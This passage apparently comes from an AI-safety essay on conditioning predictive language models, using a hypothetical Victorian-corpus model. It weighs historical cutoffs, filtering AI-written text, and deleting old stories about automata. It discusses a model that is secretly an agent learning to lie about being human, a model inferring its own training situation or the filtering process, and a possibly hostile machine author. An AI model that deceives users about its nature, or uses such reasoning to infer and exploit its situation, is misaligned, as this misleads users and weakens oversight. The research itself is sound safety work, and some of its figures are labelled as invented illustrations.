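| Scientist AI | possible, but the text becomes evidence to judge | avoided if users ask only what is true | possible, but training doesn't reward exploiting it | none lost, but all of it needs converting | gives probabilities, so writing needs a generator |

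Predicting only humans has another drawback, because the model would claim to be human if a user asked what it was. Hubinger and colleagues note that this could confuse users, and that the draft EU AI Act of the time would have banned covert impersonation of humans. They consider having the model predict a person pretending to be an AI, like the chess player inside the Turk, or having a second model rewrite the answers so that the speaker claims to be an AI. They warn that either arrangement might be strange enough to make the model predict a real AI. If the model were actually an agent and not a predictor, training it to claim to be human would teach it to lie.

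Safeguards that leave text about AI in the training data are weakest at preventing a model from inferring its own situation. A modern model trained on no AI-written text could still learn from research papers how people train predictors and test them with prompts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest removing prompts from the training data so that the model won't expect to be continuing one, but the papers would still describe them. The knowledge claim has some force here, since a model can hardly recognise its own situation without knowing that such a situation is possible.

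A historical cutoff is the simplest of these safeguards for a treatise that needs only Victorian physics. It doesn't require developers to identify AI writing, though they must still exclude text written after the cutoff. It is useless for current research, where developers would have to combine careful filtering and labelling with modest requests, or build something like the Scientist AI predictor.

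### When to delete the old stories

Deleting passages about automata from a Victorian corpus would remove very little text, but finding the right passages would take some work. A search for "automata" would return T. H. Huxley's 1874 essay on whether animals are automata, which is about physiology, and could miss Butler's imagined machines where he uses other names for them. A modern language model could sort the passages more accurately. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, it could process TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens for about $5,400.

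How much deleting the stories helps depends on what users request. Suppose the stories make a machine author sixteen times as likely, as in one of the invented results for the proposed experiment. For the excellent treatise, deleting them would lower the 1890 model's posterior for an AI author from one in a million to about one in sixteen million, which hardly matters. For the barely possible treatise, with hoaxes left out, the posterior would fall from one half to about 6%. That is a large improvement, but 6% is still too high if the machine might be hostile, and asking for a less extraordinary book would reduce the probability far more.

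Deleting old stories about artificial minds could also backfire, because a model can learn from them that people usually write the lines machines speak in books. Without them, the model would have less reason to attribute a machine's memoir to a novelist, though it might still make the connection from old novels narrated by coins. Hubinger and colleagues warn that when developers remove whatever contradicts a desired scenario, the model may start predicting the filtering process. For example, a model trained on Victorian texts might find reviews of the deleted novels and learn that thinking machines had been filtered out of its data, rather than that nobody had imagined them.

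The case for deleting old stories is strongest when developers intend to present the model as a machine. Even then, the experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that good examples would help far more, and that once a model trained on them has been post-trained, filtering adds little. Old stories make up a much smaller share of a Victorian corpus than the removed text did of the corpus in those experiments, so deleting them would probably help even less. Developers should write good examples first and delete the stories only if tests show a further benefit.

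Deleting the stories might also be worthwhile if a model can detect signs of a machine author but needs a story to interpret them, or if the twin-model experiment showed that the stories' effect grew with the quality of the passage. Without such evidence, developers would do better to remove modern introductions and notes from old books.
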